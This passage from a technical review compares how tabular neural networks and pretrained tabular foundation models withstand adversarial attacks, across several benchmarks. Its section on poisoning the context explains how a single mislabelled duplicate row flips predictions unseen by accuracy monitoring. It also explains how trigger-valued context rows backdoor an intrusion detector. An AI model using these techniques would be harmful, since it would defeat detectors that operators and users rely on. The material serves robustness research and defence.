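Adversarially trained conventional networks are still ahead on the loans, where TabTransformer reaches 69.9%, and on the hospital data, where RLN reaches 66.6%. The paper's introduction also reports 81.5% for an adversarially trained STG on the loans, but its results table gives 13.4%. On phishing URLs, TabICL with the context defence is competitive, with a robust accuracy of 75.6% and about 59 false alarms per 1,000 legitimate URLs. The estimate for an adversarially trained STG was 72% to 77%, with 76 false alarms per 1,000.

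A fourth dataset, HELOC, records homeowners' credit histories. CAA reduced TabPFN to 0.3% there, and the context defence raised it to 35.4%. The same defence raised TabICL from 10.9% to 40.8%. The best usable adversarially trained conventional network, RLN, reached 24.5%.

### Poisoning the context

An attacker who can write to the context can cause a misclassification without altering the query. In Alparslan's experiment, the attacker picks a test row to misclassify and replaces a random context row with an exact copy of the test row, labelled incorrectly. On 30 datasets with numerical features, and contexts of at most 2,400 rows, a single copy flipped 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's on average. Three copies flipped almost all of them. The average AUC on the other test rows changed by at most 0.001, so ordinary accuracy monitoring wouldn't reveal the attack.

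Alparslan could see the cause directly in the weights of TabPFN's vote. When one falsely labelled copy flips a prediction, it gets only 31% of the weight on average, while the share of the genuine rows of the wrong class rises from 11% to 45%. The false label therefore also makes real examples of that class look more relevant. In TabICL, the copy turns the query's vector towards the average vector of the wrong class.

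Copies with the correct label had the opposite effect, and a single copy corrected 79% of TabICL's original mistakes and 84% of TabPFN's. This fits the explanation above for why the context defence works.

Conventional models share this weakness. Alparslan trained three of them on the same poisoned rows, and one copy of a poisoned row flipped 98.7% of a random forest's correct predictions, 52% of those of CatBoost (another tree method) and 1.8% of a logistic regression's. However, a false row affects a conventional model only after retraining, whereas if a pretrained model uses a live context, the attacker can add the row just before the prediction and delete it afterwards.

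A backdoor lets the attacker reuse the same feature changes for many queries. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, the attacker sets a few features to an extreme value in some context rows and labels those rows benign. The model should then classify any malicious connection with the same extreme values as benign. On one intrusion-detection dataset, with ten such rows in a context of 2,000, TabPFN-2.5 classified 95.9% of the malicious connections with these values as benign, and TabICL 99.7%. XGBoost misclassified none, but it had trained on clean data, so the comparison doesn't show that it is safer.

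Attackers did much less damage when they could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows entered the context. Filling a fifth of the context with rows close to the opposite class caused no systematic loss of accuracy. Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested broader contamination on 49 datasets in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*. Flipping the labels of the most central rows lowered TabPFN's average score from 0.854 to 0.828 and XGBoost's from 0.828 to 0.782. TabPFN may therefore cope better than XGBoost with broad contamination, even though one well-placed row can determine an individual prediction.

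An exact copy is easy to catch by searching the context for duplicates of the query before each prediction. Slightly altered copies would be harder to find, and Alparslan didn't test whether they work as well.

### Pretraining for robustness

The clearest comparison between adversarial and standard pretraining is theoretical. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies simplified transformers that classify points drawn from bell-shaped clusters. Adversarial pretraining on many such tasks makes the network optimally robust on new ones, with no further adversarial training. Standard pretraining can't achieve this even with unlimited tasks and examples. However, the robust network loses some accuracy on clean data and needs more labelled examples in its context.

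Real tables are much messier than Gaussian clusters, and no one seems to have pretrained a full-size tabular model on attacked queries. Several models with "robust" or "adversarial" in their names train on difficult tables rather than attacked rows. Peroni and colleagues trained TabPFN V2 on another 90,000 synthetic tables, about 1% of the number in its original pretraining. Most were of kinds on which it does worse than conventional models. *RAD-TFM* also requires the synthetic tables to resemble real ones from the target domain. APT, a 2025 model that Djilani and colleagues describe, pretrains on tables from generators that keep adapting to produce harder ones.

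Running a full CAA attack on TabPFN V2 before and after the extra training by Peroni and colleagues could provide the missing test of whether training on difficult tables also helps against altered rows. The two versions are the same network with different pretraining, and a full attack on a model of this type takes about an hour on average.

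## What do evaluations outside TabularBench find?

Work by other groups gives little evidence for or against TabularBench's ranking of architectures. The largest comparison, *TabAttackBench* by He, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), covers a plain perceptron and two transformers, but TabTransformer is the only network in both benchmarks. Its attacks can also break any rule that relates one feature to another. Other studies mostly attack tree models or use attacks so permissive that every model fails.

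### How common are rules between features?

Dyrmishi and colleagues checked which rules the 53 attack papers in their review take into account:

| Rules | Papers (of 53) |
|---|---|
| Any rule about what changes are feasible | 44 |
| Valid ranges, types and categories | 38 |
| Features the attacker can't change | 33 |
| Relations between features | 28 |
| Relations between features, enforced explicitly | 19 |
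| Ranges and types, fixed features, and relations together | 13 |

Only 19 of the papers, about a third, enforce relations explicitly, and 14 of them use rules written by hand from domain knowledge. The nine papers that handle relations only implicitly mostly rely on a generative model to have learned them from real rows. That is a weak guarantee, since Dyrmishi and colleagues cite a study in which up to 99% of generated rows broke the rules.

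Still, 19 papers is more than the 2024 attack paper suggests, since Simonetto and colleagues credit only their own attacks there with handling relations.

The review excludes benchmarks that reuse existing attacks, so its counts describe how researchers design attacks, not how they compare architectures. Researchers can enforce every constraint in an attack but test it on only one network.

### A perceptron and two transformers without relation rules

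He and colleagues trained logistic regression, a multilayer perceptron, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer on 11 datasets. Most of the datasets cover subjects with no obvious attacker, such as wine quality and particle physics. The simulated attacker has full access to the model and may alter rows of either class.

The benchmark uses five gradient attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step, the basic iterative method (BIM) takes several small ones, and PGD adds a random starting point. In these three attacks, the budget limits how far each feature can move on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack look for the smallest change that alters the prediction.

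A typical budget of 0.3 per feature allows a total $L_2$ change of up to 0.67 on data with five features and 2.1 on data with 50 (this reference's arithmetic). TabularBench allows up to 0.5 in both cases.

He and colleagues report that, on the three datasets with categorical features, attacks need larger budgets to succeed as often against either transformer as against the perceptron or logistic regression. On the eight purely numerical datasets, logistic regression is the most vulnerable, and the order of the other three models varies.

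The success rates themselves appear only as curves, but the appendix lists the budget at which each curve levels off. These are the figures for PGD:

| Dataset | Numerical / categorical features | Logistic regression | Perceptron | TabTransformer | FT-Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6 / 8 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Electricity | 7 / 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| COMPAS | 8 / 8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |
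| Higgs | 28 / 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| house_16H | 16 / 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| jm1 | 21 / 0 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Breast cancer | 30 / 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| White wine | 11 / 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Red wine | 11 / 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Phoneme | 5 / 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| MiniBooNE | 50 / 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.3 |

These budgets don't show a clear advantage for TabTransformer. Its curve levels off at a higher budget than the perceptron's on five datasets, a lower budget on three and the same budget on three. The budgets are a poor measure of robustness, because one curve may level off at 60% success and another at 100%. Logistic regression's curve levels off at a higher budget than the perceptron's on five of the eight numerical datasets, even though logistic regression is the more vulnerable model there.

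TabTransformer should behave like a perceptron on the numerical datasets, yet on house_16H, jm1 and phoneme its curve levels off at three times the perceptron's budget. If He and colleagues followed the original design, attention can't explain this gap, which must come from details such as layer sizes, normalization or random initialization. A similar gap on mixed data would then be weak evidence that attention helps.

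Clean accuracy may also distort the comparison. He and colleagues treat an attack budget of zero as the baseline for natural accuracy, which suggests that they count rows the model already misclassified as successful attacks. If so, the attack success rate on the Higgs data starts at 36% for logistic regression and 27% for FT-Transformer, before the attacker changes anything.

### Categories the attacks barely touch

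FGSM, BIM and DeepFool change almost none of the categorical columns when they attack the three neural networks on mixed data. On Adult and COMPAS, they mostly change numerical features, so the categorical input to TabTransformer's attention layers stays almost the same. These attacks therefore can't show whether attention protects a network from an attacker who changes categories.

PGD is the only attack that consistently changes categories. It alters about half of the categorical columns, which He and colleagues attribute to the way it pulls rows back within the budget. A simpler explanation could be its random starting point. Each category has its own 0/1 column, and most hold 0. A random start moves each value up or down with equal probability, and clipping to the allowed range undoes the downward moves. About half the columns would then hold values such as 0.2, which no real row contains.

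TabularBench would count an invalid row as a failed attack, whereas TabAttackBench doesn't check validity when it calculates its success rate. PGD's altered rows can also be very far from the originals. On Adult, their average $L_2$ distance is 4.42 for the perceptron, nearly nine times TabularBench's limit.

### When a larger budget makes an attack fail

BIM's success rate against FT-Transformer fell on several datasets as the budget grew. On MiniBooNE it dropped from 100% to about 40%. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so the network can't have become safer and the drop must have come from the attack.

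He and colleagues confirmed this by reducing the step size from 0.2 to 0.05 and doubling the number of iterations to 20, after which the attack's success rate stayed high at every budget. With the default settings, a test at a large budget would have made FT-Transformer look much more robust than it is. The same check would be useful on any benchmark, because if robust accuracy rises with the attacker's budget, the attack needs fixing before anyone ranks the models.

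### Success against imperceptibility

TabAttackBench also scores how noticeable the altered rows are, using four measures: the $L_2$ distance from the original row, the share of features changed, the share of altered rows that are statistical outliers, and the size of each change relative to how much that feature normally varies. The outlier measure uses the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between features. It can flag an unusual combination of values even when each value is normal on its own, so it partly substitutes for relation rules.

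On the Adult dataset, nearly all the rows produced by FGSM, BIM and PGD are outliers, compared with 14% to 46% of those produced by DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. He et al. conclude that DeepFool best balances success and imperceptibility.

The combined score has a flaw, however. It rescales the four measures and takes their harmonic mean,

$$H=\frac{4}{\frac1{m_1}+\frac1{m_2}+\frac1{m_3}+\frac1{m_4}},$$

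where lower values mean less noticeable changes. He and colleagues chose this mean so that a bad result on one measure would stand out. But the harmonic mean is most sensitive to small values, which are the good ones here. An attack with values of 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.01 gets 0.04, while an attack with 0.1 on all four gets 0.1 (this reference's arithmetic). The score favours the attack that is far more noticeable on three of the four measures.

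The score ranks attacks rather than architectures. *Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection* (2026) still cites the benchmark as evidence that TabTransformer is robust, on the basis that attacks need substantially larger budgets against transformers than against a perceptron. This is true at most for the mixed datasets. The paper compares its own TabTransformer with a decision tree, which doesn't show how robust TabTransformer is relative to other neural networks.

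### An attack that beats every model

*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that uses only the model's predicted class. The attack estimates how much each feature contributes to the prediction and concentrates on the most influential ones. It changes features at random until the class flips, narrows down where the flip happened, then moves features back towards their original values for as long as the class stays flipped. It keeps values within valid ranges and categories, but the paper lists no specific relations between features.

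The models are logistic regression, four kinds of tree model, TabPFN, and the language model RoBERTa with and without fine-tuning. On three small datasets, the attack succeeds 100% of the time against every model. On the other two, forest cover and credit card approval, it succeeds 100% of the time against RoBERTa without fine-tuning and between 95.4% and 97.6% against the rest. These differences are too small to rank the models. Apart from RoBERTa without fine-tuning, a decision tree is the easiest model to attack on the forest data and the hardest on the credit data.

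The main results don't report how far the altered rows moved, and an attacker with enough freedom can turn any row into a real member of another class. The Balance-Scale dataset shows this problem clearly because its labels follow from physics. With a weight of 3 at distance 2 on the left and a weight of 2 at distance 2 on the right, the scale tips left. If the attacker changes the right-hand weight to 4, the scale tips right. A model that answers "right" is then correct, but the attack counts as a success.

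Kazoom and colleagues also reprint 2021 results by Agarwal and Ratha, who attacked several models on the credit data. Their black-box attack succeeded on 60.7% of rows against a deep network, 62.4% against a shallow one, 59.5% against logistic regression and 32.4% against a decision tree. The percentages fit a test set of 173 applicants, so the results for the deep network and logistic regression differ by two applicants (this reference's arithmetic). The tree's advantage looks larger, but it may depend on the attack, since the newer method succeeds on 95.7% of attempts against a decision tree on the same dataset.

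### Repairing rows after the attack

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* gives a similar warning, based on tests of one intrusion detector, a CatBoost tree model with four features. Silva and colleagues ran two attacks designed for images, with and without constraints on integer and categorical features. Boundary Attack starts from a misclassified row and moves towards the original. HopSkipJump estimates the direction of the decision boundary from the model's outputs.

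| Attack | Predictions changed without rules | Predictions changed with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 68.8% | 9.4% |
| HopSkipJump | 81.8% | 42.9% |
| A2PM | – | 89.2% |

The attacks ignore the rules while searching, so these results don't show that the rules protect the detector. The code rounds the numbers and restores valid categories only after the search ends, which often moves the row back to its original class. The 2021 experiment that used a solver to repair PGD's botnet rows failed for a similar reason.

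A2PM, an attack designed for tables, uses only valid values and changes 89.2% of predictions, cutting the detector's accuracy from 99.3% to 11.3%. It took 0.17 seconds for 1,000 rows, compared with seven minutes for Boundary Attack. The detector is very fragile under these constraints, but the two adapted image attacks mostly fail to reveal this.

Averaging over attacks hides this fragility. The tool combines several kinds of damage into a robustness score from 0 to 100, where higher is better. Under attacks that stay within the rules, the detector averages 65, which the tool labels "robust". If only the most effective attack for each goal counts, the score is 13, or "not robust". The average is higher partly because it includes an attack that changed no predictions.

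*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* leaves relations between features to future work. It evaluates only one model, so it can't rank architectures, but it shows how a ranking could be wrong if each network faced the same poorly adapted attack.

### Cost instead of distance

A distance budget may not match what an attack costs in practice. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, give the example of a fraudster who switches from an Android phone to an iPhone. No standard distance captures that change well, but it has a price. They replace the limit on distance with a limit on cost:

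$$c(x,x') \le \varepsilon .$$

The cost can differ by feature and direction, so raising a value may cost more than lowering it. They also consider an attacker who wants a profit. If a successful altered row $x'$ earns $g(x')$, the attacker uses it only when

$$g(x')-c(x,x') \ge \tau ,$$

where $\tau$ is the minimum acceptable profit. If the gain depends only on the original transaction, this is the same as giving each row its own cost budget, $g(x)-\tau$. An attacker would spend more to get a \$2,000 fraud past the detector than a \$200 one.

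Robust accuracy does not reflect this difference. If two fraud detectors each miss ten of 100 attacked transactions, they have the same robust accuracy. But if the missed payments are \$200 each for one detector and \$2,000 each for the other, the losses are \$2,000 and \$20,000. Among the 53 papers in the systematic review, Dyrmishi and colleagues found only one that measured an attack by the money a bank lost.

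Accounting for how hard each feature is to change in real life could also alter how architectures compare. In TabularBench, switching a category may exceed the distance budget even if the switch would be easy in practice. A network that relies on easily changed categories could therefore score well there and still be easy to fool.

Kireev and colleagues report that training a model with defences that treat every row as equally important can weaken it against attackers who value some rows more than others. Defences designed for profit-seeking attackers worked well against both those attackers and ones who value all rows equally.

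### Tree ensembles beside neural networks

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* provides the closest comparison of trees and neural networks under relation rules. It attacks XGBoost and a random forest alongside TabularBench's five networks. Only the MOEVA half of CAA works on trees, so the table compares the trees' scores with the networks' 2024 scores under MOEVA alone. All values are robust accuracy in percent.

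| Model | Phishing | Loans | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 58.2 | 55.4 | 68.8 |
| VIME | 56.5 | 24.1 | 59.4 |
| Random forest | 48.3 | 27.5 | 11.0 |
| RLN | 23.6 | 0.8 | 67.7 |
| TabTransformer | 18.2 | 10.7 | 59.2 |
| TabNet | 17.5 | 0.8 | 13.9 |
| XGBoost | 16.3 | 10.3 | 35.7 |

In these results, tree models as a group are neither more nor less robust than neural networks. The random forest ranks third on phishing URLs and second on loans, while XGBoost ranks last on phishing URLs, just behind TabNet. Both tree models do worse than four of the networks on the hospital data, but the forest's low score is partly due to missed cases, since it identifies only 49.3% of the dying patients before any attack.

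### What is still untested under relation rules

No ranking under rules that relate features to each other includes the plain perceptron or FT-Transformer yet. TabAttackBench covers both but doesn't enforce such rules, and Baviskar's tests of a perceptron only limited features individually. Simonetto and colleagues attacked two networks under relation rules in 2021, but each was on a different dataset, with no other architecture tested for comparison.

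There is even less evidence on SAINT. TabularBench and TabAttackBench both omit it, and neither Kazoom and colleagues nor *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* attacks it.

The perceptron is the easiest gap to fill because TabularBench's software already supports it. CaFA would be a useful second attack, but its rule-mining method can't handle many constraints. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* excludes CaFA for the phishing, loan and hospital data for this reason.

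### Do the studies agree with TabularBench?

TabTransformer looks fairly robust in TabAttackBench, but its robust accuracy under CAA is less than 9% on TabularBench's phishing and loan data. These results don't necessarily conflict, because TabAttackBench compares TabTransformer with a perceptron and logistic regression, while TabularBench compares it with STG and VIME. TabTransformer could be more robust than the perceptron but less robust than STG.

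The attackers also differ. TabAttackBench has no genetic search like CAA's and leaves most categories unchanged, but it gives the attacker a larger budget and accepts impossible rows. Some of these differences raise the scores and others lower them, so one benchmark's results can't be converted into the other's.

A study must attack at least two of the same architectures to independently check TabularBench's ranking. Only one study below clearly does this, but it reuses TabularBench's trained networks and attack, and it shares several authors with the benchmark. Its results agree with TabularBench's, which shows that the attack is repeatable, but not that newly trained networks would rank the same way.

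| Study | Networks shared with TabularBench | Other models compared | Same relative position? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* | All five | TabPFN, TabICL, XGBoost, random forest | Yes, except that RLN and TabNet swap places on phishing URLs |
| He and colleagues | TabTransformer | Logistic regression, perceptron, FT-Transformer | Can't tell from one shared network |
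| *Boundary-Seeking GAN-Augmented TabTransformer for Adversarially Robust Intrusion Detection* | TabTransformer | Decision tree | Can't tell from this comparison |
| Kazoom and colleagues | None | Logistic regression, tree models, RoBERTa, TabPFN | No shared network |
| *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* | None | CatBoost | No shared network |

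## How stable are the rankings?

TabularBench's published tables show how the order of the five architectures shifts when one condition changes at a time. After standard training, STG ranks first on every dataset, though it ties with TabTransformer on the botnet data. It also stays first when the attack searches for longer and, by a smaller margin, when the distance budget doubles. The order of the other four architectures varies by dataset. After adversarial training, the order on phishing URLs is close to the reverse of the order on hospital patients. These results come from one trained copy of each network, and retraining could change the rankings.

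### From one dataset to another

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It is 1 when the orders are identical and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. For $n$ networks without ties,

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between network $i$'s two ranks. Here is the calculation for the phishing and loan data after standard training, ranking the networks by robust accuracy under CAA:

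| Network | Phishing rank | Loan rank | $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| VIME | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| TabNet | 3 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| RLN | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
| TabTransformer | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 |

The squared rank differences add up to 12, so $\rho = 1-\frac{6\times12}{5\times24} = 0.4$. Most of the disagreement comes from TabTransformer, which is last on phishing URLs and second on loans.

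The next table covers all three pairs of datasets. All rank correlations in this section were calculated for this report from the 2024 figures. The last column excludes networks that fail the MCC filter on either dataset in the pair.

| Datasets | Standard, all five | Standard, without STG | Adversarial, all five | Adversarial, usable only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and loans | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.5 (3 networks) |
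| Phishing and hospital | 0.5 | 0.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 (4 networks) |
| Loans and hospital | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 (3 networks) |

After standard training, the model rankings on different datasets correlate positively only when STG is included. Without it, the correlations are zero or negative, so the order of the other four models on one dataset doesn't help predict their order on another.

After adversarial training, the four usable networks rank in exactly opposite orders on the phishing and hospital data, so collapsed models don't explain the disagreement. STG and VIME lead on phishing URLs but trail RLN and TabTransformer on the hospital data. STG's shifted decision threshold explains only part of this, because its estimated 56% to 63% at the old false-alarm rate would still put it behind RLN and TabTransformer.

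Five networks are too few for firm conclusions from these correlations. They can finish in only 120 different orders, and if the orders on two datasets were unrelated, a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction would still occur 45% of the time, and one of at least 0.8 would occur 13% of the time. Only perfect agreement or perfect reversal would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With four networks, even a perfect match or reversal would occur by chance one time in 12. With three, the correlation can only be ±0.5 or ±1. STG's record is somewhat stronger evidence, because the chance that some network would come first on all three datasets at random is 4%.

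Tiny differences in score can also change the correlations a lot. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* reran CAA on *TabularBench*'s trained networks, and RLN and TabNet swapped places on phishing URLs, where only 0.2 points had separated them. That swap alone raises the correlation between the phishing and hospital rankings from 0.5 to 0.8. Using the misprinted 50.3% for STG on the hospital data would lower it to 0.15.

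The table omits the botnet data because the networks' ranks on it depend on very few rows. After adversarial training, the four usable networks score between 94.0% and 97.1%, a difference of about 13 rows. TabTransformer and STG differ by one row.

Adversarial training also reorders the networks within a single dataset. The correlation between the rankings before and after adversarial training is 0.6 on phishing URLs, 0.2 on loans and −0.3 on the hospital data. Without the unusable networks, the correlations are 0.8, 0.5 and −0.4. A ranking under standard training is therefore a poor guide to which network will be best after adversarial training.

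### Testing without the domain rules

The table sets TabularBench's scores for the attack that ignores the rules beside those under CAA, in percent, for networks with standard training.

| Network | Loans, no rules | Loans, CAA | Phishing, no rules | Phishing, CAA | Hospital, no rules | Hospital, CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 82.5 | 8.9 | 74.6 | 45.9 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 90.1 | 10.8 | 77.1 | 60.9 |
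| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 71.3 | 50.3 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 59.6 | 58.0 | 77.3 | 63.8 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 29.9 | 11.0 | 73.1 | 5.3 |

On the loans, RLN appears untouched at 68.3% when the attack ignores the rules, but CAA flips every bad loan it catches. The gap arises because invalid rows count as failed attacks. Let $r$ be clean recall, $f$ the share of critical rows that the attack flips, and $v$ the share of those flipped rows that are valid. Then

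$$\text{robust accuracy} = r - f\,v .$$

If every altered loan breaks an equation, $v=0$ and robust accuracy equals clean recall, even if the network got every altered loan wrong.

On the loan data, all five networks score the same without the rules as they do on clean recall. STG has the lowest clean recall, so it ranks last without the rules even though it is the most robust network. The rank correlation between the loan scores without the rules and under CAA is −0.4. It is −0.5 on phishing URLs, where RLN ranks first without the rules and STG only third. The two rankings agree better on the hospital data, with a correlation of 0.7, but TabNet's score there falls from 73.1% without the rules to 5.3% under CAA. On the botnet data, TabNet ranks second without the rules and last under CAA.

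The same problem can distort a comparison of training data. When the attack ignores the rules, adding synthetic rows from GOGGLE seems to ruin RLN's robustness on phishing URLs, lowering its score from 90.1% to 3.9%. Under CAA, the score falls only from 10.8% to 3.9%, because RLN had little robustness even without the synthetic rows. Adding TableGAN rows also lowers TabTransformer's score, from 82.5% to 2.0% when the attack ignores the rules and from 8.9% to 2.0% under CAA.

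Simonetto and colleagues conclude that attacks without constraints can't reliably assess robustness. After adversarial training, however, the unconstrained attack and CAA rank the usable networks in the same order on all four datasets. On the loan dataset this is a coincidence, because the unconstrained attack still measures only clean recall. VIME scores 65.5% under that attack and 10.4% under CAA.

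The list of rules can also vary. Simonetto and colleagues count nine relations for the loan data in one table and ten in the appendix. Dyrmishi and colleagues warn that incomplete or badly specified rules can let invalid rows through or restrict the attack too much. If a loan rule were missing, adding it would turn some of CAA's successes into failures, and the networks fooled in those cases would move up the rankings.

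### Larger budgets and longer searches

Simonetto and colleagues repeated CAA on networks with standard training, using distance budgets of 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 5. Each cell gives the robust accuracy in percent at those budgets, in that order.

| Network | Phishing | Loans | Hospital | Botnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 31.5 → 8.9 → 0.6 → 0.0 | 23.8 → 7.9 → 2.2 → 7.1 | 61.9 → 45.9 → 22.6 → 2.6 | 95.3 → 95.3 → 95.1 → 86.5 |
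| RLN | 36.5 → 10.8 → 2.7 → 2.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 → 0.0 → 0.1 | 69.8 → 60.9 → 41.5 → 2.2 | 95.2 → 94.0 → 94.0 → 94.0 |
| VIME | 69.7 → 49.5 → 15.9 → 0.4 | 17.0 → 2.4 → 0.3 → 2.2 | 61.4 → 50.3 → 27.8 → 8.4 | 56.1 → 40.8 → 34.0 → 34.0 |
| STG | 81.4 → 58.0 → 16.1 → 0.0 | 59.5 → 53.6 → 38.5 → 48.9 | 70.3 → 63.8 → 50.2 → 7.8 | 95.3 → 95.3 → 95.3 → 95.3 |
| TabNet | 21.9 → 11.0 → 2.3 → 1.6 | 0.7 → 0.4 → 0.4 → 0.3 | 29.4 → 5.3 → 1.9 → 5.2 | 0.0 → 0.0 → 0.0 → 0.0 |

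STG comes first or ties for first on every dataset up to a budget of 1. Its lead over VIME on phishing URLs shrinks from 11.7 points at the smallest budget to 0.2 at a budget of 1. At that budget, STG's score varies by 3.1 points between runs of the attack. On the hospital data, STG's lead over RLN grows from 0.5 points to 8.7.

At a budget of 5, the ranking on phishing URLs and hospital patients means little, because every network scores below 9%. If features run from 0 to 1, this budget lets an attacker move 25 features across their full range, which could turn a row into a genuinely different case.

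Some scores rise when the budget increases from 1 to 5. On the loan data, STG goes from 38.5% to 48.9% and TabTransformer from 2.2% to 7.1%. The attack must have become less effective, as BIM did in TabAttackBench, so STG's true score at a budget of 5 is no higher than 38.5%, apart from random variation. This may be because CAPGD's first step is twice the budget and overshoots.

The length of the genetic search matters most on the phishing and botnet data. These are the scores after 50, 100, 200 and 1,000 generations of MOEVA, at the usual budget of 0.5:

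| Network | Phishing | Botnet |
|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 9.3 → 8.9 → 7.0 → 3.8 | 95.3 → 95.3 → 95.3 → 95.1 |
| RLN | 11.3 → 10.8 → 9.9 → 9.1 | 95.8 → 94.0 → 24.1 → 0.0 |
| VIME | 53.8 → 49.5 → 34.7 → 28.5 | 76.0 → 40.8 → 6.0 → 0.2 |
| STG | 64.5 → 58.0 → 48.2 → 43.7 | 95.3 → 95.3 → 95.3 → 95.3 |
| TabNet | 14.0 → 11.0 → 5.9 → 0.3 | 0.1 → 0.0 → 0.0 → 0.0 |

On botnet traffic, the longer search that breaks RLN and VIME doesn't make STG misclassify any more rows, and TabTransformer misclassifies only about one more. RLN's score stays at 94.0% as the distance budget rises from 0.5 to 5, so a larger budget alone wouldn't have exposed its weakness. The attack needed more time to find valid rows.

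STG's 58.0% on phishing URLs is also too high, since a longer search lowers it to 43.7%. VIME's score falls even more, so STG's lead over VIME grows from 8.5 points to 15.2. On the hospital data, running the search for 1,000 generations lowers every score by less than five points and leaves the order unchanged. On the loan data, it makes no clear difference.

Running CAPGD for 100 iterations instead of ten lowers scores by at most four points. The ranking changes mainly among the three fragile networks on phishing URLs, where TabNet then scores 10.5%, TabTransformer 8.3% and RLN 7.9%. The order of these three changes in almost every test, so their order at the standard settings isn't worth interpreting.

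For adversarially trained networks, Simonetto and colleagues tested only selected models and plotted the results as curves. They report that on phishing URLs, the best VIME, RLN and TabTransformer models trained with synthetic data remain more robust than those trained without it, even when the attack runs longer. These curves compare training methods within each architecture, so they don't show whether a stronger attack would change the order of all five architectures after adversarial training.

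### Would retrained networks rank the same way?

The zero deviation in clean recall already suggested that TabularBench's five seeds repeat only the attack, not the training.

The tests of CAPGD's components also suggest that the networks did not differ between seeds. When Simonetto and colleagues removed the attack's random starting point, the standard deviation of robust accuracy fell to zero for all 20 networks. Some variation would have remained if the networks had differed.

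The published deviations leave out both the effect of retraining and the uncertainty from testing on a limited sample. If each hospital score is based on about 1,000 patients, its sampling error is about 1.5 points, so STG's 2.9-point lead over RLN could be partly due to chance even without retraining.

Retraining a network changes its initial random weights and the order of its training rows. STG's gate noise and VIME's random masks add further variation. A retrained STG might close different gates and rely on a feature that borrowers can change, and a retrained RLN might keep different inputs. The low variance Shavitt and Segal measured in RLN's predictions doesn't rule this out, because two models can make similar predictions on unaltered rows and still fail on different altered ones.

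No published study seems to have retrained these tabular networks and attacked each copy under domain rules. Evidence from other settings is mixed. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures certified robustness, the share of inputs for which a mathematical proof shows that no small change can alter the prediction. Across ten seeds, certified robustness had a standard deviation of 28.8%, and the best and worst models were 83% apart. The paper contrasts this with a 2021 study by Picard, in which an image classifier's clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1% across 50 seeds.

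Adversarial training on images can be far more repeatable. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports five reruns on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The standard deviation of clean accuracy was 0.18% with the paper's own method, and robustness was stable too. Tabular networks may be less stable, given how often TabNet collapsed in TabularBench.

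A single seed can also put two methods in the wrong order. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise and BECON, two defences meant to stop people from adapting a released model for harmful purposes. With the first seed, RepNoise had a harmful score of 15.7 and BECON 27.5, where lower is better. The order reversed with each of two more seeds, where RepNoise scored 44.4 and 36.9 and BECON stayed below 25.

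How much retraining would matter for the tabular networks depends on its unknown standard deviation, $\sigma$. Suppose that retraining spreads every network's robust accuracy along a bell curve of the same width, and that the published gap $g$ between two networks is the true average gap. The chance that a new pair of training runs would reverse their order is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{g}{\sigma\sqrt2}\right).$$

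The table applies this to STG's lead over the runner-up after standard training (this reference's arithmetic).

| Dataset | Runner-up | Gap in points | $\sigma=1$ | $\sigma=5$ | $\sigma=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | TabTransformer | 45.7 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Phishing | VIME | 8.5 | under 0.1% | 11% | 27% |
| Hospital | RLN | 2.9 | 2% | 34% | 42% |

Only extreme variation between training runs would erase STG's lead on the loan data, but its lead on the hospital data could easily disappear. If $\sigma$ were 5, the phishing gap would be about twice its standard error with three training runs per architecture, while the hospital gap would need about 24 runs per architecture to reach the same ratio. Attacking the retrained copies would be quick, since CAA took at most about three minutes per run on these networks.

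### Attacks newer than CAA

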